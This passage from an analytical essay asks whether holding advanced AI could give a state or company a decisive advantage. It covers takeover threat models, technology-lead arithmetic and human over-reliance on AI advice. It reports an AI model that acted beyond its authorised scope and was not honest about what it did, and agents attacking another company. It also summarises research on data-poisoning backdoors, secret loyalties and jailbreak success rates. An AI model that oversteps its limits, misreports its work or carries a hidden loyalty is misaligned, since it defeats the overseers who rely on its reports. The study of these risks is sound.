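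People also needed the means to use what they knew. In May 1941 Bernard Freyberg, the British commander on Crete, learned a great deal from decoded messages about the coming German airborne attack, including its date. He had almost no air support and lost the island within two weeks, though historians still argue about whether he also misread the intelligence. A year later, American codebreakers worked out that the Japanese navy was about to attack Midway, an atoll in the Pacific. The American fleet was waiting with three aircraft carriers, and it sank four Japanese carriers and lost one. Without any carriers to send, the Americans would have gained little more from their intelligence than Freyberg did from his.

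The historian Harry Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley Park, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war in Europe by at least two years. The estimate can't be checked, but even on his account the Allies would probably have won without codebreaking, with the help of American factories and the Soviet army. This supports only a modest form of the third premise, since an edge in knowledge helped strong countries win faster. Showing that such an edge could let a weak country beat strong ones would require a different precedent.

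People who think a small group with AI could take over the world sometimes see a precedent in the Spanish conquests of the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had helped bring down the Aztec Empire, which had millions of subjects. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, with 168 men, while an Inca army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. On this reading, the Spaniards needed more than steel and horses, and they won partly because they understood the situation better. Pizarro knew that Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler Montezuma, whereas Atahualpa had little idea what the Spaniards might do.

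Historians have several objections. Matthew Restall argues that accounts of a few exceptional Spaniards leave out most of the people who did the fighting. The Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs supplied the great majority of the troops who besieged the Aztec capital, and had their own aims. The city's defenders had driven Cortés out and killed hundreds of his men before those allies and a smallpox epidemic weakened it. Atahualpa had just won a civil war, which may have begun because an earlier epidemic killed the previous emperor. The famous conquests are also a biased sample because they leave out expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them eventually reached safety.

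Cunning still matters despite these objections. Cortés had to find the Aztecs' enemies, work out what they wanted and keep them on his side, and an AI might be very good at that kind of work. But he used armies and grievances that already existed, so the conquest of Mexico is poor evidence that the same skill would have worked against a united and healthy country. In Peru, the Incas also soon acquired some of the Spaniards' equipment and experience. Within about five years of Atahualpa's capture, the Inca leader Manco was fighting the Spaniards on horseback, and his soldiers were using captured Spanish weapons.

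## Whether a lead can be kept

The Incas learned to use Spanish horses and weapons too late to save their empire. The fourth premise is that a holder's rivals would also be too late, because they couldn't buy, copy or rebuild its AI in time. If AI speeds up progress in general, they might have only months or even weeks to do so.

### Thirty years of progress in three

Many people who doubt that anyone will gain a decisive advantage from AI expect a "soft takeoff", in which AI speeds up progress gradually and in many places at once. Christiano has compared it to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. On this view, no single project could make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, and the others would trade with one another, steal from the leader and ally against it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo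 (2019) accepted Christiano's comparison but argued there was still at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo believes that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily shoot down planes built 30 years before them. Several great powers advanced at about the same rate and kept one another in check, but he argues that if one of them had got 30 years ahead, it could have conquered the rest. If progress is ten times as fast, a three-year lead is equivalent to a 30-year lead at the old pace. If it is 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead is less than four months. Leads of this length are fairly common in technology today.

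A 30-year lead may be too short, at least for some holders. Kokotajlo thinks the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910, but its planes and tanks would soon have needed fuel and spare parts that nobody in 1910 was making. The 30-year figure also comes from comparing great powers. If Luxembourg had had weapons 30 years ahead of everyone else's, it would still have had hardly any soldiers to use them. A small country or a company would presumably need a longer lead.

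Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could get so far ahead without out-inventing everyone else. In his model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard its discoveries, and can use its own plus any that others publish. Suppose ten projects each make ten discoveries a year and publish them all, while an eleventh makes ten a year and publishes none. After five years, the ten can use 500 discoveries and the eleventh can use 550, although it made only one in eleven of them. If having more discoveries also helps a project make new ones faster, the gap widens further.

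This works only if the eleventh project can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and successful spying to become 10 or 100 times as common, because they depend on people and institutions that wouldn't change that quickly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but still didn't build a bomb until four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo also didn't think a leading project would have to sell its discoveries at once, since the AI company DeepMind had lost money for years with its parent company's support.

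Britain did try to hoard its industrial inventions. It banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but in 1789 Samuel Slater left for America, having memorized the design of a cotton-spinning mill. Kokotajlo answers that secrets leak much more easily from an entire economy than from an AI project, and that Britain would have had to keep its secrets for decades.

Kokotajlo sketched one way this might happen. The leader starts a year ahead and its lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That would require progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast as it was then. At 10 to 100 times, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, which may or may not be enough.

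### Idea leads and clock-time leads

Kokotajlo later found a much bigger mistake, which as far as he could tell none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries a leader has that its rivals lack. A clock-time lead is how long the rivals would need to reach the leader's current position. If the rest of the field finds 100 ideas a year, the eleventh project's 50 hoarded ideas put it six months ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 a year, the same 50 put it only 18 days ahead, and it would need to hoard 500 to stay six months ahead.

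If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If the leader instead makes only 10 per cent of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars and providing 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration. The leading car still pulls slightly further ahead in metres, but its lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

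An invented example illustrates how strong this effect can be. A leader has 1,000 ideas and its rival has 100. The leader's total grows tenfold every three years, and 90 per cent of its new ideas also reach the rival. At the start, the rival needs about 11 months to reach 1,000 ideas. Three years later, the leader has 10,000 ideas and the rival has 8,200. The leader is now ahead by 1,800 ideas instead of 900, but the rival needs less than three months to reach 10,000.

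If this continues, the size of the original lead stops mattering. When the leader keeps a share *s* of its new ideas to itself, the rival ends up with a fraction 1 − *s* of the leader's total, and the clock-time lead settles at

3 × log₁₀(1/(1 − *s*)) years.

The last column below gives the speed of progress, compared with the industrial era, at which that lead would be worth 30 years:

| Share of new ideas the leader keeps to itself | Eventual clock-time lead | Speed at which it is worth 30 years |
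|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 days | 220 times |
| 30% | 5.6 months | 65 times |
| 50% | 11 months | 33 times |
| 90% | 3 years | 10 times |

A leader stays well ahead if most of its speed comes from its own secret discoveries, but is soon only weeks ahead if most progress is public. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. In this model, such a company could gain one at a speed within Christiano's range of 10 to 100 times, but one doing 10 per cent could not. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He wrote that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

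The strength of the feedback loop also matters, because when it is strong, more of a leader's acceleration comes from its own discoveries. The model assumes that published ideas reach everyone immediately and that all ideas are equally useful. One reader of the correction thought that technological progress might speed up much more than spying and leaking, which would make hoarding easier. Kokotajlo agreed, but wasn't sure that this would offset the shrinking of clock-time leads. Another reader expected the easiest discoveries in each field to come first, so a project might improve very quickly at one thing and then stall while a rival improved at something else. A leader might then have an overwhelming advantage in a single field without being ahead in general.

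### Which lead decides a contest

A commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to take over the world would depend on a lead in ideas rather than in clock time. If it does, the shrinking number of days may not matter. A fighter plane with 50 improvements that the enemy's planes lack is just as good whether the enemy is six months or 18 days behind. Kokotajlo replied that this might be right. He had assumed that a lead in clock time decides contests and that the lead needed shrinks as progress speeds up, but he suspected that a better model would use ideas directly. He thought historical data could support such a model if they showed that the number of years needed had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

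The idea-lead view would save part of his original argument. The leader that keeps only 10 per cent of its new ideas to itself still has a growing idea lead, so if progress kept accelerating past 220 times its old speed, even that leader would eventually be the equivalent of 30 years ahead. However, 50 extra ideas probably matter less to a project that already has 10,000 than to one that has 500. If the advantage depends on the ratio between the two projects' totals, the leader in this example never gets more than about 11 per cent ahead in the long run.

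Time also matters because the leader has to turn its ideas into something it can use, so a short lead in clock time is most dangerous when the leader's discoveries don't need factories. If a new warship takes two years to build, a rival that gets the design 18 days late can launch its own ships 18 days after the leader does, which leaves the leader very little time to win a war. Software takes much less time to put into use. A new way of breaking into computers may work on the day somebody discovers it, and 18 days might be long enough to do enormous damage.

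### Companies and states

Christiano, whose comparison Kokotajlo started from, doesn't think a company could gain a decisive advantage, but he doesn't rule it out for a major power. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as saying it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expects this to take less and less time if progress accelerates.

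A government can fund a secret project more easily than a company can. A company that won't sell its discoveries earns less than rivals that sell theirs, so it can buy fewer computers. Rich investors can make up the difference for a while, but if AI is making the rest of the economy grow very fast, a budget that was generous one year may look small two years later. A government already has an army, and it can tax the whole growing industry to pay for the project. Its revenue rises as the industry grows, so it doesn't have to sell anything.

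Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, with the help of its technology, rather than by fighting a war. The persuasion experiments described earlier give this only limited support, because the changes in opinion mostly faded within months. The fading may matter less to a company that needs the support of a few hundred officials, since it can keep talking to them.

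Rivals could also pool their discoveries and keep the leader out. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than an ordinary trade embargo, because he thought AI progress depended heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He also pointed out that a successful coalition is itself a project that could have a decisive advantage, though ten governments would probably find it harder than one to agree on conquering the world. That difference might be small if, as Kokotajlo expected, only a few people controlled the coalition.

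### How a capability spreads

Companies publish some of their research, and employees who move to a competitor take much of the rest with them. A company that rents out its model can keep the trained parameters on its own computers, so customers can use the model without seeing how it works. But the company no longer has sole use of the capability. A foreign ministry that rents the model gets much the same benefit as the company's own government, even if nobody in the ministry's country could build anything like it.

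Customers can also copy some of the model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a method known as distillation. And a rival can learn from a model without using it. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, rivals learned that a model solves hard problems much better if its developers train it to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open-weight reasoning model. By the same account, developers of open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

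Theft could be much faster. The Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium before it could use its stolen bomb design, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters only needs enough chips to run them. In August 2026, OpenAI was strengthening the protection and encryption of its parameters as part of tighter security for its most capable models. But a thief doesn't get the researchers and computers that produce the next model, so a leader that was improving quickly would soon be ahead again.

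A developer that releases an open-weight model permanently gives up exclusive access to it. Rivals can study the model and train it further.

A shortage of computing power can slow all this down, but perhaps by less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with a little over a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index because developers found many ways to use computing power better in the three years between the two models. A shortage of chips more directly limits what a follower can do with a model once it has one. If two governments have the same model and one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies and investigate ten times as many questions at once.

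Private data can give a holder another advantage. Kokotajlo notes that a product with more users gives its developer more data, which can help it build a better product. A government can also give its system intercepted messages and embassy reports. A rival that downloads the same model gets none of this data, and for many questions about what another country is planning, the secret reports might be more useful than a better model.

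### How far behind the followers are

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models were behind the best closed ones, whose parameters only the developer has. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better than it. The average lag was four months. On the index, open-weight models were behind by an average of 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

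The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they required it to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level.

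Epoch AI's previous measurement, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and about 7 points. Kokotajlo's correction implies that the lag should shorten as progress speeds up, if most progress is public. AI seems to have been improving faster, but the lag has grown by a month. Perhaps the leading companies now keep more of their discoveries secret, though that difference is too small to be much evidence.

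A rival that always stays just three or four months behind can still face a considerably better model the whole time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model that was 3.4 months older. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60.

The open-weight models' scores may also overstate their abilities. Edwards and Emberson say that these models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers put more effort into improving scores on public ones. On a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, they trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention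 it received. But they think that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models from the summer of 2026, can do many of the same programming tasks as the models that made Anthropic rich.

Companies with closed models are closer together. GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top and none lasting 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* credits the finding to Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee, who counted every increase in the score as a change of leader, including increases too small to be statistically significant.

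The seven-week figure is for a single model, and a company can lead for longer by overtaking its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 likewise took the lead from another OpenAI model, o3-pro.

Countries hold the lead for longer still. Every model to reach the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. When an American company loses the lead, it normally loses it to another American company, which fits Christiano's view that a state is more likely than a company to get well ahead.

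Even a seven-month lead is not very long by Kokotajlo's standard. It would match a 30-year lead in the industrial era only if progress were now about 50 times as fast, and a four-month lead would do so only if progress were 90 times as fast. AI itself may be improving at something like that rate, but a country also needs ships, aircraft and satellites to win a war, and these are not improving nearly as fast. On the public figures, nobody's lead currently looks long enough to be decisive. A rival only four months behind could still lose badly if progress became much faster or if hacking alone could decide the contest.

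### What the public doesn't get

All these measurements depend on models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public results, and Edwards and Emberson warn that the leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The real lag may therefore be longer than four months. Edwards and Emberson's data, for example, list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and without a score.

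In 2026, companies also began releasing some capabilities only to users they had chosen. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test, it exploited a flaw in a hardened web browser to take control of a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI gave a small group of testers full access to these capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI wouldn't name the companies.

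Everyone else gets a model that should refuse to help with such attacks. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping, the model refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI has other safeguards that might have stopped it. Not releasing the model would keep the capability exclusive more securely, because anyone who gets round a released model's safeguards can use it.

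The American government's access to Astra is close to what the fourth premise requires, but only in one field and perhaps not for long. OpenAI plans to offer the advanced capabilities to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and Fortune reports that the company sees selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic may already have something similar. Five months earlier, it had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive work.

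Companies sometimes restrict access by region too. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* analysed 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including cases in which the companies released models later in the EU and UK than elsewhere, or not at all. A user in London waiting for a model already available in New York is behind by the length of the delay, because of restricted access rather than a failure to invent the technology.

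Developers can also use a model themselves before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described it as the company's most capable model. Developers spend some of this time on testing, but their researchers can also use the model to work on the next one while everyone outside the company still has the older one.

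These delays would matter more if progress sped up. The highest score on Epoch's index rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, a model that its developer withholds for three months is about 3 points better than what the public has. At ten times that rate, the lead would be about 33 points, which is the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

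Outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead the companies are internally. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had "broadly deployed", which leaves open whether it had better ones it hadn't released. OpenAI had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra a few days before the release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR needed special access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess their risks, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. A foreign government without such access would have to rely on spies or guess.

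The leader's true lead is not always longer than it appears. An unreleased model may be unreliable or too expensive to run, and the followers have unreleased models too. If two companies each hold back their best model for three months, comparing their public models still gives roughly the right gap. The comparison misleads most when one side is much more secretive than the other, or when someone compares a company with its customers.

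Secrecy can also slow the leader down. After some of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research experiments where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then gradually allowed these experiments again under tighter controls. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". A follower with weaker models has less to protect and can work more freely, so it can gain ground while the leader spends time guarding its lead.

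## Who holds the advantage when people rely on the system

The fifth premise is that the people said to hold the system also direct it. A government could have a model that no rival can copy and still not control the decisions it makes with the model's help. To hold the advantage, people need more than ownership of the computers and the authority to sign the plans. They also need to be able to tell the system's good advice from its bad advice, to act if they lose the system, and to be sure that nobody else has shaped the advice.

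The minister who signs the fuel-rationing plan fails all three tests. She can't check the plan. If the system stopped working in the second week of the emergency, nobody in the ministry would know how to change the plan when a tanker failed to arrive. She also wouldn't notice if the plan slightly favoured one haulage company.

She may still get an excellent plan, and her country may come through the winter better than its neighbours. Failing the tests does her no harm while the system is accurate and does what she wants. It matters when the advice is wrong, or when the supplier wants something she doesn't, because she can't find out. She can also pass the tests to different degrees. She has more control over rationing than over a defence plan, because she can see within days whether the hospitals have run out of fuel, while the defence plan's results may take ten years to appear.

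### Accepting wrong answers

People often accept wrong answers from AI even on questions they could check themselves. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person tried seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

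In the first experiment, two-thirds of the participants had a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently explain the tempting wrong answer to others. When participants consulted it, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong, a large difference (Cohen's h = 0.81). They were also more confident than people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

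Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be rational. If people used the chatbot the same way however accurate it was, then by their figures it would raise people's accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Most current systems would easily beat that on most questions.

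But people can benefit from advice without being able to judge it. Suppose the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, and people rejected its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong, and people would accept 40 of them and reject 10. They would also reject 69 right answers, so only about one in eight of their rejections would be justified.

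Money and feedback helped participants reject the chatbot's wrong answers, but they still accepted most of them. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them at once whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. A minister has stronger motives than a 20-cent bonus, but she almost never learns within seconds whether a decision was right. In an emergency she also has less time. When participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle, regular users of the chatbot solved 71 per cent of them when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong.

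A decision-maker can also admit that she doesn't know, and then wait or send someone to find out. AI advice seems to make people much less willing to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3 per cent. In another, AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

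Penalties for wrong answers made only a modest difference. When participants gained or lost 10 cents on each answer and saw a reminder before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those without it. The effect of AI was just as strong when its answer appeared unrequested, as in many search engines.

The film questions exaggerate the problem in one respect, because Marcoccia and colleagues wanted the AI to be wrong and participants had little reason to expect this. The researchers also tried three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The puzzle experiments are more worrying for a government, because anyone can check the price of a ball in under a minute, but the minister can't check her plan at all.

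People don't defer to AI on everything. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared people's judgements of whether statements were truthful with an AI's. With a low-accuracy AI, people disagreed considerably more when it called a statement deceptive than when it called one truthful (d = 0.62), and they tended to move further from its judgement the more confidence it reported. If people accept a fluent plan but reject an unpleasant accusation, their choices may depend more on how the message feels than on whether it is right. For example, a minister who trusted the system's rationing plan might ignore its correct warning that an ally was lying to her.

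### Doing without the system

A holder could lose its system if a supplier cut it off in a dispute or an enemy attacked the data centre. The holder might also switch the system off itself, as OpenAI did with some uses of its most advanced models after the attack on Hugging Face. Its people would then have to do the work without it, and they may have become worse at that work.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested this on 1,222 people. One group worked on a series of problems with an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. A control group did all the problems without AI. The table shows the share of the last three problems that each group solved, excluding people who failed basic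 checks.

| Task | People analysed | Had AI earlier | Never had AI | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably overestimated the effect. It excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment fixed this with a pretest that everyone took without help, and the effect shrank by more than half. People who had used AI also skipped more of the last problems, although in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

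The participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. They had missed some practice, and some may have been less willing to make an effort once they stopped getting easy answers. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day, or it might grow over months of daily use. They cite two studies of more realistic situations. In one, help from GPT-4 during maths practice made high-school pupils worse at problems they later did alone. The other, an observational study, raised the concern that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI.

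How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints or explanations may just have been more determined, though the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

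An organisation can lose more skill than its individual members can. A ministry that relies on AI for ten years may stop hiring planners, and the older ones will retire. It could keep a small team that regularly plans without the system, as armies practise navigating without satellites. The team would be cheap compared with the system, but its plans would usually be worse than the AI's, so it would be an obvious target for budget cuts.

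### When the truth is hard to check

In the puzzle experiments, the researchers made the AI give wrong answers. Developers could also unintentionally train an AI to mislead people. Forethought, a research organisation that works on preparing for advanced AI, calls this problem "epistemic misalignment" in *AI for AI for Epistemics* and describes it as one of the two biggest risks from rapid progress in epistemic tools.

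Suppose a company wants to train an AI to give wise advice on foreign policy. It needs a way to score the advice, and it can't wait twenty years to see how each policy turns out. So it asks people which of two answers they find more helpful, and trains the AI to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. This works well at first, because sensible answers usually seem more helpful than foolish ones. With more training, the AI also gets better at whatever else wins approval, such as sounding confident, flattering the reader or listing many facts. Eventually its answers may be subtly wrong but so convincing that the people who might have noticed the errors miss them.

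A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an answer's rating is the sum of its quality and its persuasiveness, which vary independently and follow bell curves. If their standard deviations are q and p, then the share of a highly rated answer's lead over the average that comes from quality is, on average,

q² / (q² + p²).

The share is a half when quality and persuasiveness vary equally, but only a tenth when persuasiveness varies three times as much as quality. Even then, choosing the highest-rated answers improves quality slightly. It does harm when truth and persuasiveness conflict, such as when the honest answer is that nobody knows. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that such conflicts are common enough to worry about, since participants could hardly tell when they had received false information.

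Forecasting is less exposed because forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes. If an AI gives a 70 per cent chance to each of 100 events and only 40 of them happen, anyone can see that it was badly overconfident, however well it explained its forecasts. Developers can also train directly on such results. Forethought notes that very long-range forecasts lack this protection, and that a forecaster people trusted enough could affect the events it predicted.

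Later events never settle conceptual and moral questions in this way. The minister can check the plan's estimate of how much diesel the hospitals need against what they use next week, but no such check will show whether it was right to treat heating a village as more important than keeping a factory open. Forethought's example is whether digital minds are conscious. A civilisation that got this wrong might give control of the universe to machines that feel nothing, or mistreat an enormous number of conscious ones. Such mistakes threaten the fifth premise more than ordinary errors do, because they can change what people want. A government might win every contest it entered while pursuing goals its advisers had gradually talked it into.

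Developers also use AI systems to judge other AI systems, because people are slow and expensive. Small errors might then grow from one judge to the next. Suppose an AI judge approves 2 per cent of bad arguments, and developers use it to train the next judge. If each new judge makes 10 per cent more mistakes than the one before, the rate after ten generations is 5.2 per cent. If each makes 10 per cent fewer, the rate falls to 0.7 per cent. After one generation the rates are 2.2 and 1.8 per cent, a difference that would be hard to detect even with a reliable answer key, which doesn't exist for moral questions. Forethought doesn't claim to know how to make the errors shrink. It also offers no measurements of how much less accurate any existing tool has become, so epistemic misalignment is still mostly a prediction.

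### An adviser that recommends itself

The other main risk Forethought identifies is trust lock-in. An early tool wins users because it is the first that works reasonably well, and others adopt it because so many people already trust it. Users begin to ask it which sources and products to rely on, and it recommends itself and criticizes its competitors. A better tool may then attract hardly any users. The early tool could belong to someone with a political agenda, but Forethought thinks a mediocre product with ordinary commercial incentives is perhaps more likely.

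The minister's department might get into this position by using its AI system to assess bids to replace that system. The assessment would be detailed and the system had been useful before, so the officials would have no reason to suspect anything. They could avoid the problem by asking a different system or by testing the bidders on last year's shortages, but only if they thought to do so.

Buyers have other sources of information for now. The top model on Epoch AI's index has changed every few weeks, and anyone can look up the scores. Lock-in seems more likely in areas without such scores, such as deciding which news stories are true. Forethought adds that people who worry about lock-in might make things worse by holding back, since some tool will be first whatever they do.

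Lock-in would also weaken a holder against its rivals. A government that kept a mediocre adviser for ten years would fall behind one that kept switching to better ones, and its defeats might eventually make it look for the reason. A holder that was already dominant wouldn't get that warning, and could go on trusting the adviser that had brought it to power long after the advice had stopped being good.

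### Hidden loyalties

The minister's system might also have a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal when somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The loyalty can be narrow, so that a specific phrase triggers a specific action, or broad, so that the model looks for opportunities and decides how to use them.

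Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list foreign governments and a company's own staff among those who might secretly tamper with an AI system, and they expect the main method to be corrupting its training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. After DeepSeek trained R1 on it, users could get round the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed didn't grow with the size of the model, although this may not hold for the far larger models at the frontier.

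A planted trigger could do a lot of damage in government, for example by giving intelligence analysts consistently low estimates of an enemy's strength, or giving ministers briefings that favour a foreign power. Banerjee and Aarne say crude political bias is fairly easy to detect, and they think current models lack the awareness and skill to scheme for an attacker across many situations, though they expect this could change soon. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train open-weight models to have simple secret loyalties that behavioural tests fail to detect. They also mention a widely available model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this may not have been deliberate and people did notice it.

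A hidden loyalty would be much harder to notice if the AI acted on it cautiously. Suppose a government's AI recommends suppliers, and its loyalty to one firm raises that firm's share of close cases against a rival from 50 to 55 per cent. By the usual sample-size formula, an auditor would need about 780 close cases to have a good chance of detecting this, even if she already suspected the right firm. Unlike a corrupt official, who can favour a firm at one desk, a corrupt model does so at every desk where the government has installed it.

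If an AI system with a planted loyalty guided a state's most important decisions, the decisive advantage might go to whoever planted the loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) starts from the possibility that someone could use planted loyalties to seize power. That person might be a developer's chief executive or a foreign spy, and the government that believed it held the advantage would be carrying out that person's plan. A rival that steals or downloads a leader's model runs a similar risk, because it may acquire whatever the leader has hidden in it.

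### Systems that steer their users

Nobody holds the advantage if the system pursues goals of its own. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, but they can't be certain what goals it has learned. As Forethought points out, an AI with unintended goals and a tendency to seek power might mislead people on the questions they can't check, while answering everything else correctly. It could give the minister an excellent rationing plan for years and use the trust this earned to influence one decision about who controls its data centre.

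Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope and wasn't always honest about what it had done. Acting without permission is far less serious than plotting against a government, and the tests caught it. But misreporting its actions is a serious fault in a system that people supervise mainly by reading its reports.

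A system with its own goals could also pass them on to its successors. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among those who might tamper with a model. AI gets more opportunities to tamper as it does more of the work of building its successors, and tampering becomes easier if the holder reviews less of that work to speed up development.

### Ways of staying in charge

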